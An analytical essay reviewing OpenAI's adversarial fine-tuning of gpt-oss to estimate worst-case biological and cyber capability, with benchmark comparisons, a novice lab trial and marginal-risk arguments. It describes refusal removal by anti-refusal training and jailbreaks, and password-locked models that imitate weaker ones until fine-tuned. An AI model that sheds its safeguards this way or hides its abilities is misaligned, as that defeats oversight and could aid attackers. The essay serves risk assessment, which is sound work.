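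A low score can support a stronger conclusion than a high one. Wallace and colleagues argue that doing well on their cybersecurity tests does not guarantee that a model has reached High, but doing badly strongly suggests that it lacks skills it would need. The same reasoning applies to biology if the skill is necessary and the novice cannot get it elsewhere. A novice whose model is bad at troubleshooting might still learn from a video, ask an acquaintance, or repeat the experiment until it works.

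The outside reviewers recommended leaving ProtocolQA out of OpenAI's thresholds because it covers real troubleshooting imperfectly. OpenAI kept it as a required part of the assessment, arguing that it gave a unique safety signal and that removing it would leave a major gap. Both positions are reasonable, but the choice mattered because low ProtocolQA scores were among OpenAI's main reasons for placing models below High. If the test was a poor guide to real troubleshooting, those scores were weaker evidence for that placement.

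Another way to examine a proxy is to measure how well people do with the models' help. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), a study by Scale AI and SecureBio, tested whether language models help novices with biology tasks on a computer. According to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, novices with AI assistance scored 28% on the VCT, against an average of 22% for experts. The latest models scored 55% to 61% on their own. The novices may have used different models, so the comparison is inexact, but it suggests that people can get much less out of a model than its own score implies, even on a written test.

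### A laboratory trial with novices

The best evidence on hands-on laboratory work comes from *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), a randomized trial with 153 novices. Participants had access to a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Most were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of practical experience in the main techniques. They worked alone towards stated goals, without written procedures or instruction beyond safety training.

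The researchers randomly assigned 76 people to use the internet without AI and 77 to use the internet with the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. These models ran without the safety classifiers that can block biological requests. All participants had received four hours of training in using language models. The staff who assessed the results did not know which group each participant was in.

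The trial used five tasks that together represented making a virus from its known genetic sequence. Three of them formed the core of that process: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed all three, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The trial found no significant effect.

So few people in either group succeeded that the trial could have missed a real benefit from the models. The researchers had planned the trial assuming success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. Using the rate they actually observed without AI, they calculated that a trial of this size would have had only a 36% chance of detecting an effect if AI had doubled the odds of completing the core sequence.

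The results on individual tasks give slightly more reason to think that AI helped. People with AI had higher success rates on four of the five tasks. The largest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8% of people with AI succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without it, although this narrowly missed statistical significance. The gap was larger and significant among participants who attended at least 35 sessions, but this was one of several comparisons, so some caution is needed. The researchers also divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them.

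After seeing the results, Hong and colleagues fitted a single statistical model to all five tasks. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Fewer members of the AI group completed the core sequence, but the model still estimated that AI made success on it 1.32 times as likely, because it also used information from the other tasks and from differences between participants. A modest benefit is the most plausible reading, but the trial does not rule out a moderate handicap or a substantial benefit.

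The participants' behaviour helps explain why high benchmark scores did not lead to a larger advantage. Benchmark questions come from experts, who include the relevant details and use the right terms. A novice may leave out an important observation or fail to notice a wrong answer. The models gave usable instructions for growing cells but often produced incorrect sequences and reagents for the DNA task. Joe Torres, one of the researchers, told Hindustan Times that models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". The novices in the 2023 Llama 2 exercise had the same trouble with much weaker models.

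Some of the missing skill was also hard to convey in text. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model, probably because sterile technique and the appearance of healthy cells are easier to show than to describe. In the AI group, 40% never uploaded an image for a model to examine. People who used the models more did not do better at growing cells, though better training in how to use them might have helped.

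The trial is especially relevant to gpt-oss because participants could use o3, the main closed model that OpenAI compared gpt-oss with. A model can match o3 on written tests and still give a novice only limited help in the lab. If a fine-tuned model passes an expert baseline, its developer therefore has reason to investigate further, but has not shown that novices can now do what experts do. A score well below the baseline on a skill that novices need is more reassuring, provided that the developer trained and tested the model properly.

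The trial does not establish a limit on what AI can do for novices. Participants mostly used models from the first half of 2025. GPT-5 was available only for about the last two weeks, and stronger models have appeared since. Participants used ordinary assistants that nobody had retrained for biology, and had little practice in getting good answers from them. However, the researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain. Hong and colleagues warn that their results may not be a suitable estimate of "worst-case frontier risk", which OpenAI was trying to estimate for gpt-oss.

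## What the fine-tuned gpt-oss could and could not do

After malicious fine-tuning, gpt-oss answered written questions about creating biological threats better than human specialists did. But it was worse than a typical specialist at working out why an experiment had failed, and it scored below o3 on most tests.

OpenAI published results for both the near-final checkpoint, tested by Wallace and colleagues, and the released version, covered in the model card. For comparison, the researchers used a helpful-only copy of o3 to represent what an attacker could get from the hosted model by tricking it into answering or by splitting a harmful request into innocent-looking parts. OpenAI did not give o3 the extra biological training that gpt-oss received.

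### Results test by test

The table combines the rankings from Wallace and colleagues with those in the model card from OpenAI.

| Test | Fully fine-tuned gpt-oss against o3 | Against human experts |
|---|---|---|
| Gryphon Free Response (long written answers) | Below | Above their score of about 20% |
| Tacit knowledge (multiple choice) | One point above in the research paper, below in the model card | Above the 80th percentile (63%), below the consensus (80%) |
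| Virology troubleshooting, older SecureBio set (multiple choice) | Below | Above the average (40%) |
| ProtocolQA (short answers) | Below | Below the median (42%) |
| TroubleshootingBench (short answers) | Below | Below the 80th percentile (36.4%) |

Scores rose most on Gryphon Free Response, where the released model scored zero because it refused to answer and the fully trained one scored higher than the experts. But the biological training was not necessary for competent answers. According to OpenAI, every gpt-oss version without refusals and the rival models all seemed able to pull together relevant information on all five stages of creating a biological threat.

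This was also the only one of the five tests in the table on which fine-tuning moved gpt-oss across the expert line. On tacit knowledge questions, for example, the model picked the right answer more often than about four in five specialists did, but the biological training did not lift it above the experts' consensus.

Protocol debugging was the clearest weakness. OpenAI confirmed that gpt-oss never refused a ProtocolQA question, so refusals cannot explain the low score. OpenAI also added synthetic protocol errors to the training, but the model still scored below the expert baseline.

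Of the two debugging tests, however, ProtocolQA gives stronger evidence that gpt-oss fell short of experts, because the model scored below the median expert. On TroubleshootingBench, it scored below a threshold that only about one in five experts exceed, so it might still have matched an ordinary specialist.

gpt-oss beat the average expert on the virology questions, even though these also concern failed experiments. The format may partly explain this, because the virology test gives the model a list of possible answers, and recognising a good explanation is usually easier than thinking of one. On ProtocolQA and TroubleshootingBench, the model has to identify the fault unaided, as someone in a laboratory would. The different expert baselines may also contribute to the difference in results.

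Another limit OpenAI names is that gpt-oss handles only text. A novice unsure whether a culture looks healthy would have to describe it in words instead of uploading a photograph. An attacker could have a second model describe the image, and Wallace and colleagues mention combining gpt-oss with other language models as one method that might have raised its performance. But a description could easily leave out the detail that matters, so this would probably be only a partial solution.

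### Was it as good as o3?

The rankings in OpenAI's two documents differ on tacit knowledge. Wallace and colleagues put the fine-tuned model one point above o3, while OpenAI calls o3 the highest-scoring model in the card. The different checkpoints or chance could explain this, so the two models are best treated as tied on this test.

The accounts of SecureBio's work are harder to reconcile. Wallace and colleagues report that the fine-tuned model performed about as well as o3 on average across SecureBio's four question sets, but in the model card, OpenAI says SecureBio found the model below o3 in "overall reliability and depth".

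Both can be true, because SecureBio's assessment went beyond the question sets. It also included long design tasks, challenges in which the model worked as an agent, and manual probing by specialists. Small differences in accuracy matter more in long tasks. Suppose that a task has ten steps, that every step must be right, and that errors at different steps are independent. A model that gets each step right 70% of the time completes the task with probability

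0.70¹⁰ = 0.028,

or about 3%. At 75% per step, the probability is

0.75¹⁰ = 0.056,

or about 6%. A five-point advantage on single questions, which a small test could easily miss, has doubled the success rate on the whole task.

People can notice and correct some errors in real tasks, but the Llama 2 exercise and the laboratory trial suggested that novices are poorly placed to do so. A model's reliability may therefore matter more to a novice than its average score. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they used test scores alone to judge how much gpt-oss adds to risk, and that models might also differ in how often they hallucinate.

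In the abstract of the paper's later conference version, Wallace and colleagues still write that the fine-tuned model "underperforms" o3, and they conclude that the net new harm from releasing gpt-oss is limited. It would be more exact to say that the model was slightly behind o3 on most of OpenAI's own tests and level with it on SecureBio's question sets, though the uncertainty in most of the gaps matters more than their size.

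### Where the improvement came from

An attacker's improvement over the released model has three possible sources: ending refusals, adding a browser, and training on biology. Let S₀ be the released model's score without a browser, S₁ its score once it stops refusing, S₂ its score when it also has a browser, and S₃ its score after the full training. Then

S₃ − S₀ = (S₁ − S₀) + (S₂ − S₁) + (S₃ − S₂).

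The terms in brackets are the contributions of the three sources, in that order. Their values depend on the sequence in which the changes are made. For instance, a browser adds nothing while a model refuses to answer, but may add a good deal once the model stops refusing.

Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the biology model's improvement to anti-refusal training and the browsing tool. Their contributions varied by test. The model's score on Gryphon Free Response could not improve until it stopped refusing. It had not been refusing questions on ProtocolQA, so any direct gain there had to come from browsing or from the biological training material.

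The largest gains came from removing refusals and adding browsing and programming tools, which are the easiest parts of OpenAI's method to copy. Removing refusals was already cheap in 2023, and OpenAI published basic working versions of the tools with gpt-oss. An attacker with far less money and skill than the one OpenAI simulated could probably have obtained much of the same improvement.

It also means that the specialist training, which required the most expertise, contributed relatively little. Perhaps gpt-oss had little left to gain from such material. The material may also have been inadequate, since Wallace and colleagues say their datasets are fairly small and leave out some skills.

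### More attempts at the same question

Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI also tested whether extra computation when answering would help. They used consensus@k, in which the model answers the same multiple-choice question k times independently and its most common answer is taken as final. They found no improvement on the tacit knowledge test.

Voting cancels errors that vary from one attempt to the next, but it reinforces errors that the model makes consistently. Suppose a model gets one question right 70% of the time and another right 30% of the time, and that it always chooses the same wrong option when it errs. Its average score is 50%. With three votes, the chance that the majority is right on the easier question is

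0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.784.

On the harder question, it is

0.3³ + 3 × 0.3² × 0.7 = 0.216.

The average is still 50%, because voting helped on one question as much as it hurt on the other. With more votes, the two probabilities approach 100% and 0%, but their average stays at 50%.

A flat result could therefore mean that gains and losses cancelled out, or that the model gave much the same answer each time. Either way, asking again did not supply knowledge it lacked. But gpt-oss already did well on this test. Simple voting is harder to apply to ProtocolQA and TroubleshootingBench, where the model writes its own answers, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether more computation could improve its debugging.

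### Why cybersecurity training gained so little

In the cybersecurity half of the study, OpenAI used the same general approach and got almost no improvement. It trained gpt-oss on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, exercises in which a player breaks into a program or system to find a hidden piece of text. The researchers kept the professional-level challenges for testing and counted a challenge as solved if any of 12 attempts succeeded.

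The trained model scored slightly higher than the original on these challenges, but the difference was within the margin of error. In the model card, OpenAI puts the trained model three percentage points below o3. Without hints, every model scored zero on five harder exercises in simulated computer networks. OpenAI's documents differ on whether any model succeeded with hints.

Wallace and colleagues attribute the small gain mainly to the fact that anti-refusal training and browsing, which had both helped in biology, made little or no difference in cybersecurity. The original gpt-oss never refused the cybersecurity tests, so there were no refusals to remove. Even after training, the model did not try to browse in 74% of cases, and browsing turned up information that helped it make progress in only 4%.

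Most of the fine-tuned model's failures came from general weaknesses in carrying out long tasks. It wasted time on slow commands, misused its tools, and abandoned promising approaches too early. OpenAI had already trained gpt-oss extensively on such skills before release, and training on 264 more challenges did little to improve them.

This supports OpenAI's explanation of the biology gains, but it is not a controlled experiment, because hacking and biology require different skills and the training data differed too. A cleaner experiment would give the anti-refusal biology model the same browser as the fully trained model and compare the two on each test, with enough questions to detect a small difference.

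OpenAI tried several other ways to raise the cybersecurity scores, including asking the model to propose several next steps and choose the best. None added more than four percentage points. The researchers also estimated what would happen if an attacker simply kept trying, using the formula

P(k) = 1 − (1 − p)^(k^α).

Here P(k) is the chance of at least one success in k attempts, p is the chance of success on a single attempt, and α reflects how similar the attempts are. If α is 1, the attempts are independent, and a model with a 10% chance on each would need 14 attempts to have at least a 75% chance of succeeding. If α is 0.5, because the model keeps making similar mistakes, it would need 174.

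Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts to reach 75% on the professional challenges. An attacker could make that many attempts while privately searching public code for flaws, but would risk discovery on a live system. Repeated guessing would be even less practical in a laboratory, where each failure can waste days of work and its cause may remain unclear.

### The choice of o3 as the yardstick

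OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below High, so fine-tuned gpt-oss should also be below High if it is no more capable than o3. The comparison is conservative in one respect, because gpt-oss had special training in biology and o3 did not. If OpenAI had trained o3 the same way, the gap would probably have been wider.

OpenAI says that gpt-oss fell short of a leading closed model, but that model, o3, was no longer the company's most capable system in biology. OpenAI had treated ChatGPT Agent as High since 17 July 2025, 19 days before it released gpt-oss.

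The fine-tuned gpt-oss may also have fallen only slightly below High. METR describes o3 as close to the High threshold, so a model that roughly matches o3 is close to it too. Comparing gpt-oss with ChatGPT Agent would have given a better estimate of how far gpt-oss was from the threshold, because the two systems fell on opposite sides of it.

OpenAI treated ChatGPT Agent as High even though it, like every other model tested, scored below the median expert on ProtocolQA, a test of protocol debugging. So even by OpenAI's own practice, a low ProtocolQA score is not enough to show that a model is below High, and must be considered alongside the model's other abilities.

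OpenAI's frontier models have improved much further since then. According to SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, that model scored 68% on World-Class Biology, one of the four SecureBio tests used for gpt-oss. This was about nine points above GPT-5.5, OpenAI's previous flagship. GPT-5.6 Sol also outscored every human specialist on each of SecureBio's knowledge tests. "Comparable to o3" therefore describes where gpt-oss stood relative to OpenAI's frontier in the summer of 2025. The newer models' gains do not change whether gpt-oss meets the definition of High, because that definition uses a fixed 2021 baseline.

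### The Safety Advisory Group's conclusion

The Safety Advisory Group reviewed the results and concluded that gpt-oss-120b did not reach the High capability level in either biology and chemistry or cybersecurity, even after what OpenAI calls "robust fine-tuning" with its best training system.

The cybersecurity evidence was consistent, as the model failed the hardest exercises and barely improved with training. The biology decision was closer. OpenAI acknowledges that gpt-oss was strong on written questions about biology and harmful scenarios, but has reservations about its performance on complex protocol debugging and its inability to use images. A judgement about what novices could do with the model therefore depended heavily on the 160 short-answer questions in the two debugging tests.

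## Comparison with open models already released

The Safety Advisory Group's finding was about how dangerous gpt-oss was in itself. OpenAI also asked how much releasing the model would change, since anyone wanting an open model for biology could already download several good ones.

### Why marginal risk counted for more

Wallace and colleagues gave marginal risk more weight than OpenAI had in previous releases, reasoning that a developer has no meaningful way to intervene once the weights are public. Although an irreversible step usually calls for more caution, a developer with no safeguards to adjust mostly has to choose between publishing and not publishing, so it is natural to compare a world that has the model with one that doesn't.

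According to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), considering marginal risk helps keep interventions proportionate to the danger a release adds. Withholding a model gives up its benefits and adds little safety if an equally capable one is already free to download.

In 2024, before gpt-oss was released, Sayash Kapoor and colleagues proposed a six-step assessment of the risk that open models add. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) summarises the steps: the assessor specifies the threat, estimates the risk that exists without open models, examines existing defences, gives evidence of the added risk, considers how hard that risk would be to defend against, and states the uncertainties. OpenAI described its assumed attacker, compared gpt-oss with other models and was frank about the uncertainties. It wrote very little about defences against biological attack,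 although the same gain in capability adds more risk where defences are weak.

Even so, OpenAI did more than most evaluators to compare its model with others. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) notes that most evaluations still do not systematically compare open models with existing tools and proprietary models.

### The results against three rivals

OpenAI chose three open-weight models from Chinese companies: DeepSeek R1-0528, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen 3 Thinking. The fine-tuned gpt-oss was generally the most capable of the four, but on most tests at least one rival came close:

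- **Gryphon Free Response:** all three rivals were within the margin of error.
- **Tacit knowledge:** Kimi K2 did about as well as gpt-oss.
- **ProtocolQA:** gpt-oss was slightly better than R1.
- **TroubleshootingBench:** gpt-oss beat all three by a statistically significant margin.
- **SecureBio's four question sets:** gpt-oss scored about 3 to 5 points higher than R1 with a browser.

The scores on tacit knowledge were especially close. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports that gpt-oss scored 1.2 points below OpenAI's closed model on this test and that R1 and Kimi K2 were comparable. The best models were within five points of human experts. If the human figure is the experts' consensus score of 80%, the best models scored at least 75%.

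gpt-oss had its clearest lead on TroubleshootingBench. The original model also beat the rivals there, so the extra biological training cannot be the whole explanation. This lead is more important than one result out of five might suggest, because troubleshooting was the main skill that gpt-oss lacked when OpenAI judged it to be below High.

An invented example shows why. Suppose a project has two parts, planning and troubleshooting, and succeeds only if both go well. An existing model gets planning right 80% of the time and troubleshooting 20%. A new one gets 80% and 30%. The average score rises only from 50% to 55%, but if the two parts are independent, the chance of success goes from

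0.8 × 0.2 = 16% to 0.8 × 0.3 = 24%.

The new model succeeds 50% more often than an existing model that matches it on half of the tests. OpenAI's statement that a rival came close on most evaluations could therefore be true even if the release made a real difference.

This comparison supports only a cautious conclusion, because TroubleshootingBench is a small test, gpt-oss remained below the threshold on it, and gpt-oss led R1 only slightly on ProtocolQA, which covers a similar skill. The evidence fits a modest advance in troubleshooting and almost none in written knowledge about biological threats.

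### Two rivals that arrived during testing

At first, OpenAI mainly compared gpt-oss with R1. It added Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking when they came out partway through the work, and then concluded that these two models were advanced enough that gpt-oss did not significantly move the state of the art.

Without the newer open models, the marginal risk of releasing gpt-oss would have been less clear. SecureBio had found that the fine-tuned gpt-oss generally performed better than R1 on its question sets, in design tasks, and in manual probing. Because marginal risk depends on which models are already available, the same weights would have looked like a larger step forward if OpenAI had planned to publish them a few weeks earlier.

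There is also less evidence about the two newer models. SecureBio finished its analysis before they appeared, so it did not run its question sets on either. OpenAI compared them with gpt-oss using its own tests. That does not make the results wrong, but no outside assessor had made the same comparison, and these two models gave the most support to OpenAI's answer.

### Unequal elicitation

OpenAI treated the four models differently. Unlike gpt-oss, the rivals had no extra training and, in OpenAI's own tests, no browser. When the rivals refused to answer, the researchers used jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around refusals) and discarded any remaining refusals.

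A formula shows which way this pushes the result. Let N be the new model and let E stand for any model that attackers can already get. As before, C* is the best score that an attacker with budget B could get out of a model. The true margin is

Δ(B) = C*(N,B) − the maximum of C*(E,B) over all existing models E.

If Δ is zero or negative, the release does not raise the best score available, because attackers can carry on using an older model.

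A test does not observe C*. It gives a score s that falls short of the ceiling by some gap g, which depends on how well the testers drew out the model's abilities. Suppose, for simplicity, that the rival with the highest score also has the highest ceiling. Ignoring random error, the measured margin is then

s(N) − s(E) = Δ + g(E) − g(N).

Under-eliciting the released models overstates the new model's margin over them, and under-eliciting the new model understates it. In a hypothetical case, the new model scores 60 and the best released model scores 56, so the measured margin is 4 points. If the testers missed 2 points of the new model's capability and 8 of the released model's, the ceilings are 62 and 64, and the true margin is −2. If they missed 10 and 3, the ceilings are 70 and 59, and the true margin is 11.

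OpenAI's unequal treatment of the models mostly makes its comparison cautious. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they underestimated the rivals' worst-case capabilities, and they expected most differences in set-up to favour gpt-oss. If Kimi K2 can match a fine-tuned gpt-oss on tacit knowledge without additional training or a browser, giving it both could only strengthen the case that gpt-oss added little in that area. The unequal set-up also makes it hard to know how much of gpt-oss's lead on TroubleshootingBench would remain under equal treatment.

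To show that the margin is small, a developer needs an upper bound on the new model's capability ceiling, C*(N), and a lower bound on the highest C*(E) among existing models. The rivals' scores are valid lower bounds, however little effort went into obtaining them. But gpt-oss's score is also a lower bound, when the argument needs an upper one. The comparison is therefore cautious only if OpenAI missed less of gpt-oss's capability than of its best rival's.

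Wallace and colleagues also compared the released gpt-oss, without a browser, with rival open models in a similar state. On most tests, another open model scored at or near gpt-oss's level. Conditions were more equal in this comparison, so it is a fairer test of the models as downloaded. But it is less informative about misuse, because two models with the same score today could have quite different ceilings, and nobody knows which model would improve most with training.

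To get some idea of how much a browser would help a rival model, OpenAI tested Perplexity Deep Research, a commercial research tool that Perplexity has implied is based on R1. This is only a rough substitute, since Perplexity may have changed the model in ways that outsiders cannot see. SecureBio did run R1 itself with a browser, but OpenAI says the software connecting the two introduced some uncertainty. If R1 used its browser badly, the gap of 3 to 5 points is an overestimate.

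The margin can also depend on the attacker's budget. gpt-oss runs on a single data-centre chip, while R1 and Kimi K2 have several times as many parameters and need much more hardware. A rich attacker might get equally good results from any of them, but a poorer one might be able to retrain only gpt-oss, so its release could help that person much more than one would expect from the scores. Wallace and colleagues note that their comparison leaves out how easy each model is to fine-tune and run.

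The comparison also depends on which existing models count. If closed models are included, gpt-oss looks even less significant, because o3 beat it on most of OpenAI's tests. However, a real attacker would have to get past refusals and monitoring that OpenAI's helpful-only copy of o3 did not have. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) says it is unclear how much counterfactual risk open models pose compared with closed ones. OpenAI chose the more demanding standard by asking specifically about other open models.

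### Small steps that add up

Even if a model's margin over existing open models is measured perfectly, a series of open releases could gradually reach a dangerous level without any one of them being a clear leap, as Wallace and colleagues acknowledge. The *International AI Safety Report* calls this the "boiling frog" scenario.

Here is an invented example. The best open model scores 50 on some test of dangerous skill, and the danger threshold is 66. Developers agree that an advance of less than 3 points is too small to matter. Each new release scores 2 points above the last, so after n releases the best score is

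50 + 2n.

The first release raises it from 50 to 52, the second to 54, and so on until the eighth reaches the threshold of 66. Each developer can truthfully report that its model was no notable advance on what people could already download, even though the eight releases together add 16 points.

Measurement error makes the problem worse, because chance alone can easily move a score by more than 2 points on a test as short as ProtocolQA. Each developer could honestly describe its model as within noise of the previous one. The cumulative change would be obvious only to someone who compared the latest model with one from several releases earlier.

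Measuring marginal risk cannot solve this by itself, because the baseline rises with every release. According to the report, companies or regulators must first set a stable threshold for tolerable risk, then compare marginal risk against it. In the example, a developer that checked its model against the fixed score of 66 would stop at the eighth release, even though that model was only 2 points better than the seventh.

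But withholding a model under an absolute threshold prevents far less harm once a similar model has been released. Suppose the eighth developer publishes anyway. A ninth developer with a model at 66 would then have to withhold it, although an equally capable one is already public. The ninth release might still add some risk if the model were cheaper to run or easier to retrain, but much less than the eighth did.

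Better defences would also move the threshold in the example up from 66. *International AI Safety Report* points out that a more resilient society could keep marginal risk low even as models improve. But someone would have to show that the defences had in fact improved, and not raise the threshold simply because models were approaching it.

A reference point based on the best closed models also drifts. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* recommends the most intensive testing for open releases that exceed the best closed models. This is a sensible way to find the largest leaps, but as closed models improve, an open model could pass a fixed danger threshold while still being well behind them.

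### Whether OpenAI also judged absolute risk

OpenAI applied an absolute test to gpt-oss when its Safety Advisory Group judged the model against the High threshold, which uses a fixed 2021 baseline that does not change as other developers release models. Wallace and colleagues cite both the model's absolute capability and its similarity to other open models to support their view that the release added little risk. OpenAI therefore did not rely solely on the comparison with models already released.

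It is much harder for outsiders to check how well OpenAI applied this test. METR asked for clear criteria for rating a model High, including which expert baselines it would have to exceed. OpenAI replied that it makes a holistic judgement. When METR raised the matter again, the company said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" (ones fixed in advance) for biology and chemistry. It did not disclose the thresholds, the reasoning behind them or how it had registered them. METR counted this as the one high-urgency recommendation that OpenAI had only partly addressed.

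This secrecy weakens the reply to the small-steps objection. An absolute threshold prevents drift only if it stays fixed, and outsiders cannot confirm that without knowing what the threshold is. They also cannot tell how many small steps remain before it is reached, although the fine-tuned model's similarity to o3 suggests there may not be many.

Other people can also take some of the steps using gpt-oss. METR gives the example of a biology start-up that heavily retrains the model and publishes the new weights for others to build on. OpenAI's threat model did not cover that case, and METR was not asked to assess it. A series of such improvements could make open models more capable without OpenAI or any other large developer deciding to release anything new.

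*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* cites research finding that open models are only 6 to 12 months behind the best closed ones. OpenAI began treating ChatGPT Agent as High in July 2025. If the same lag applied to biology, open models would have caught up with it between January and July 2026. Wallace and colleagues also warned that even small open models might reach High in the longer run if progress continued at a similar pace. They thought safe releases would then require more investment in society's defences and new methods, such as ways to stop users from retraining a model for certain tasks.

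## Whether the test finds the true ceiling

OpenAI's comparisons of its retrained gpt-oss with experts, o3 and rival open models all depend on how close the retrained model came to the best an attacker could get. OpenAI cannot measure that gap without already knowing the ceiling. The evidence is indirect, and comes from what OpenAI left untried and from how well fine-tuning works on models whose true ability is known.

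Wallace and colleagues name several reasons their scores may be too low. In the model card, OpenAI similarly calls its cybersecurity test results likely lower bounds, because better elicitation "could substantially increase observed performance".

### Small and narrow training data

Data for dangerous skills needs careful selection by specialists, and Wallace and colleagues say their own data was relatively small and had gaps. In cybersecurity, for example, they had plenty of cryptography puzzles but no real, previously unknown software flaws. They give no example for biology. The nearest equivalent is probably protocol debugging, where the training errors came from o3 rather than from failed experiments.

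A developer could estimate how much more data would help by training on a quarter of the existing data, then half, then all of it. If the scores on a debugging test were 30, 33 and 36, each doubling would have added 3 points, so four times the data might bring the model to 42, the median expert's score on ProtocolQA. If the scores were 30, 34 and 34, more of the same material probably wouldn't help, though a different kind might. Wallace and colleagues report no experiment like this. They plot scores over the course of the training run, which helps show how long to train but gives little evidence about what to train on.

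OpenAI's best reply is that most attackers would have worse data. A small criminal group is unlikely to put together anything better than OpenAI's mix of public and internal datasets, but a biology company with years of records of its own failed experiments might.

### Simple tools and single answers

A scaffold is the software around a model that gives it tools, keeps its notes and divides up its work. OpenAI used a basic one. Wallace and colleagues cite earlier studies in which more elaborate scaffolds, where one agent tracks a project and delegates parts of it to others, improved performance. They also say that specialist software might have helped.

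OpenAI tried extra scaffolding only in cybersecurity, and the small gain there is weak evidence about biology. The biology tests may also fail to measure the benefit of scaffolding, because a scaffold that keeps a long project organised does little for a model answering one short question. Better tools could therefore help an attacker without changing any of OpenAI's scores.

Outside reviewers recommended applying one such technique, best-of-N, to every test. The model writes N answers and a judge, usually another language model, chooses one. OpenAI declined, saying that it had done some of this work elsewhere and expected limited gains from rerunning everything. The technique differs from the voting that OpenAI tried on the tacit knowledge test. If a model answers a question correctly 30% of the time, the chance that five independent attempts include at least one correct answer is

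1 − 0.7⁵ = 0.83.

Voting would usually miss a correct answer if the model tended to repeat the same mistake, whereas a good judge would find it. But judging a diagnosis of a failed experiment may take nearly as much skill as making one, and novices are bad at it. It is unknown how well a second model would judge answers on ProtocolQA or TroubleshootingBench.

Combining gpt-oss with a different model raises the same difficulty. Take two models that each answer 36 of ProtocolQA's 108 questions correctly, with 20 of those in common. Together they have a correct answer to

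36 + 36 − 20 = 52 questions,

or 48%, which is above the median expert. Someone who picked between their answers at random would still get only 33%. Attackers could also combine two older open models with each other, so the gain from a partnership would not all be due to gpt-oss.

### Further pre-training and later methods

Reinforcement learning is good at teaching a model to use what it knows or can look up, but inefficient at teaching it thousands of new facts. Wallace and colleagues accept that many harmful capabilities depend more on bringing knowledge together than on reasoning. Further pre-training, perhaps on the documents that OpenAI had filtered out, might therefore achieve more than their method did. They did not try it, although their assumed attacker could afford a good deal of it.

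A comparison with o4-mini gives some indirect evidence against quick gains, and the model can use the browser to look up some of what it never memorised. Neither establishes what a long training run on well-chosen biological texts would do.

Methods that nobody has invented yet are harder still to allow for. Let g be the factor by which a dollar of fine-tuning becomes more effective each year. After t years, an attacker with budget B can do what would have cost

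B × gᵗ

at the time of release. If g were 3, which is only an assumption, someone with $50,000 could after three years do what once cost

$50,000 × 3³ = $1.35 million.

That is within the range of the attacker OpenAI simulated. A new technique that was unavailable at any price in 2025 would raise the ceiling for well-funded attackers too.

This objection matters less for marginal risk, because by the time such methods exist, better open models will probably exist too, and an attacker would start from one of those. It still applies to the absolute judgement, since OpenAI set no time limit on its finding that gpt-oss is below High.

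### OpenAI's reasons for thinking it came close

OpenAI's case rests partly on the quality of its training. OpenAI says the team used the company's best reinforcement-learning system, asked colleagues which settings were likely to give the highest performance, and changed the settings where necessary. A flawed training run is therefore an unlikely explanation for the low debugging scores, and few outsiders could have got more from the same data with the same general method. The test provides much less evidence about what other data or methods could achieve.

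OpenAI also points out that gpt-oss had been through extensive reinforcement learning before the adversarial fine-tuning. Wallace and colleagues think the released model "likely already has a small elicitation gap" on software engineering and AI research tasks, meaning that it has little hidden ability left to elicit. That is plausible for programming, where a computer can check answers and a developer can generate training problems in bulk. Far fewer such problems exist for laboratory troubleshooting, and OpenAI had reduced the amount of biological material in the pre-training data, so biology is a likely place for any remaining room to improve.

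The flat returns from extra computation are the weakest part of the case. METR had asked for plots showing how biology and cybersecurity scores change when the model uses more computation to answer. OpenAI supplied one plot for biology, covering a multiple-choice test on which gpt-oss was already doing well.

Longer reasoning did help on other tests, including GPQA. OpenAI describes the returns on most tasks as log-linear, so each doubling of the reasoning adds about the same number of points. OpenAI used its highest reasoning setting in the biology tests, so those scores already include that gain. But an attacker might train the model to reason for longer than that setting allows, and voting among separate answers is a poor guide to how much that would help.

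### Fine-tuning models whose ability is known

Researchers can check an elicitation method by using it on a model in which they have deliberately hidden an ability. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, trained models to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it did not. They then tried to restore the better answers by fine-tuning, without using the password. If W is the score without the password, P the score with it and F the score after fine-tuning, the share of the hidden ability that the method recovers is

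r = (F − W)/(P − W).

Nobody can calculate r for gpt-oss, because nobody knows P.

Fine-tuning on good worked answers recovered most of the hidden performance. Tasks that required long responses, such as programming, often needed only one example, while multiple-choice questions needed a few hundred. Training on one subject often unlocked others, even when each had its own password. Refusals, like password locks, suppress an ability the model still has, so these results are consistent with how easily OpenAI removed refusals from gpt-oss.

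When Greenblatt and colleagues used poor examples, written by a weaker model, fine-tuning recovered only part of the ability, however many examples they added. They noted that this finding weakened an evaluation of Claude 3 in which Anthropic had trained the model on answers from an earlier version of Claude.

They also tried reinforcement learning, which needs no worked answers, and it often recovered most of the hidden ability. It failed when the locked model almost never produced a good answer, as happened in mathematics with one very weak starting point. If a model has probability p of solving a problem on each attempt, the chance that 64 independent attempts include a success is

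1 − (1 − p)⁶⁴.

The chance that a batch of attempts includes at least one success is 96% when each attempt has a 5% chance of succeeding, but only 6% when each has a 0.1% chance. Without a success there is nothing to reward, so the model does not learn.

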